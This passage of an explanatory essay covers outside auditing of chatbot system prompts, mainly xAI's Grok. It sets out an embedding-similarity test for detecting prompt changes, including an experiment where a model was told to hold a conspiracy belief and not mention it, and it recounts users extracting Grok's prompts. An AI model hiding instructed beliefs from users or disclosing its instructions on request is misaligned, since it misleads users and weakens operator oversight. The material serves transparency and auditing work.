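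There is less evidence about the other two promises. xAI wrote in July 2025 that it was "actively monitoring" Grok after the changes, but the outdated instructions had been live for 16 hours that month, a long time for a constantly monitored bot. Outsiders can't see whether a second person now approves each change. xAI isn't among the five companies that answered the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which moved xAI from fourth to seventh place. That ranking covers much more than prompts, so it is weak evidence about this promise.

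### Detecting a changed prompt from outside

An outsider can look for leaks without seeing the prompt by asking the chatbot unrelated questions every day and searching the answers for unexpected subjects. Asking thirty questions will nearly always reveal a leak that affects a tenth of answers, but will usually miss one that affects 1%. Grok's replies on X are public, so someone could also have counted how many mentioned South Africa under posts that didn't. The reports in May 2025 lacked these totals.

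A search finds only the words somebody thought to look for. Kröger and Barkett instead test whether a chatbot's answers have changed at all. They adapted a method that Levin and colleagues had developed for finding out whether a company was using somebody else's system prompt. It works like this:

1. Write a few open questions related to a sensitive subject. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five for each experiment.
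2. Ask the chatbot each question several times and save the answers as a baseline.
3. Ask the same questions again later.
4. Convert every answer into an embedding, average the embeddings from each date, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages. The similarity is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when they diverge.
5. For each question, mix the answers from both dates, split them at random into two new groups, and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this many times.

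If nothing has changed, the real dates should divide the answers no better than a random split does. The test calculates

p = (random splits with a similarity as low as the real one, or lower) / (all random splits)

and reports a change if p is below 0.05.

Kröger and Barkett simulated the later date by changing the system prompt. In one experiment they gave the model a religious belief. In another they gave it a belief in a political conspiracy theory, told it not to mention the belief openly, and asked only general political questions. Both experiments used GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The last experiment used the long Grok 4 prompt from xAI's GitHub page, which they edited to favour a conservative Christian worldview.

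| Experiment | Changed prompts detected | Unchanged prompts wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief, three models | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Conspiracy belief, three models | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Edited Grok 4 prompt | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The conspiracy results are the most encouraging for anyone worried about slant, because the test detected a belief that the model wasn't supposed to mention. The Grok result is weaker than it looks because all 37 detections involved the same edit. They show that the test can repeatedly find one change to a long prompt, but not that it finds most changes. With only 13 unchanged comparisons, the true rate of wrong reports could also be as high as about 20%. Kröger and Barkett couldn't use the prompt from May 2025 because xAI never published it.

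The questions in the experiments were related to the beliefs in the prompts, so none of the experiments measured over-application. An auditor could run the same test on unrelated questions and, if the answers shifted, read them for leaks.

An auditor can't learn from the test what changed or whether the change matters. The test depends on the model staying the same, so an ordinary model update could trigger it. It would probably also work poorly on a chatbot that searches the web, because the chatbot's answers change with the news. The auditor also needs a baseline from before the prompt change and has to run the test while the change is live. Grok's behaviour in May 2025 lasted only hours, so a weekly check would probably have missed it.

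Asking a chatbot for its prompt is not a reliable way to learn what the prompt says. In July 2025, an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version, would not reveal its instructions. Willison later added that this might have been a display fault. When another user got the model to produce a prompt, Willison couldn't rule out that it had searched the web and copied the published prompt for regular Grok 4.

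### Publishing the prompt or keeping it secret

The February 2025 incident is the best argument for publishing system prompts. Users read xAI's prompt and found a line that the company's staff had missed, and xAI removed it. Babuschkin said this showed that "the system is working as it should". That is too generous, since the line had already affected answers, but users could hardly have identified the cause so quickly if xAI had hidden the prompt.

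Readers are good at spotting an obviously objectionable line. They are less likely to notice a reasonable-looking line, such as "Tell customers to stop using it and offer a refund", that the model also applies in unrelated conversations. Publishing the prompt therefore helps with the second reader's job but can't replace the off-topic test.

Operators have reasons to keep their prompts secret. A prompt can take a lot of work to write, and competitors can copy it, which is why Levin and colleagues wanted a way to detect unauthorised use. People who know a chatbot's rules may also find it easier to word requests that evade them. xAI addressed copying with a licence that requires anyone who distributes an altered version to publish it on the same terms, but the licence doesn't prevent evasion.

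Keeping a prompt secret also gives less protection than operators might hope. *System Prompts Leaks* contains prompts from several companies, and 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes how Grok's own website revealed the instructions for characters including a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist". Determined competitors can often get a prompt, but ordinary users have no reliable text to check a strange answer against.

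The case for publishing the system prompt is therefore stronger for a chatbot with millions of users, at least for lines about politics and other contested subjects. A small shop gains less because few people will read its prompt, but it has no reason to hide a recall notice that is already public. As a middle course, the EU's code of practice for AI developers asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, so regulators can examine it even if the public can't.

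Publishing a prompt is only useful if the text is complete and current. Even Anthropic's published prompts don't apply to businesses that use Claude through its API, and the Future of Life Institute notes that the published text omits the descriptions of the model's tools. Publishing prompts automatically, as Willison suggested to xAI, would at least prevent an outdated copy from staying online for months.

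Outsiders could put the method to its original use and check a published prompt by running the same model with it and comparing the answers with the live chatbot's. A close match would be some evidence that the company published the prompt it was using. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the live chatbot may also receive search results or other text. xAI also adds its own text to prompts sent to Grok through the API, so the comparison answers wouldn't come from the published prompt alone.
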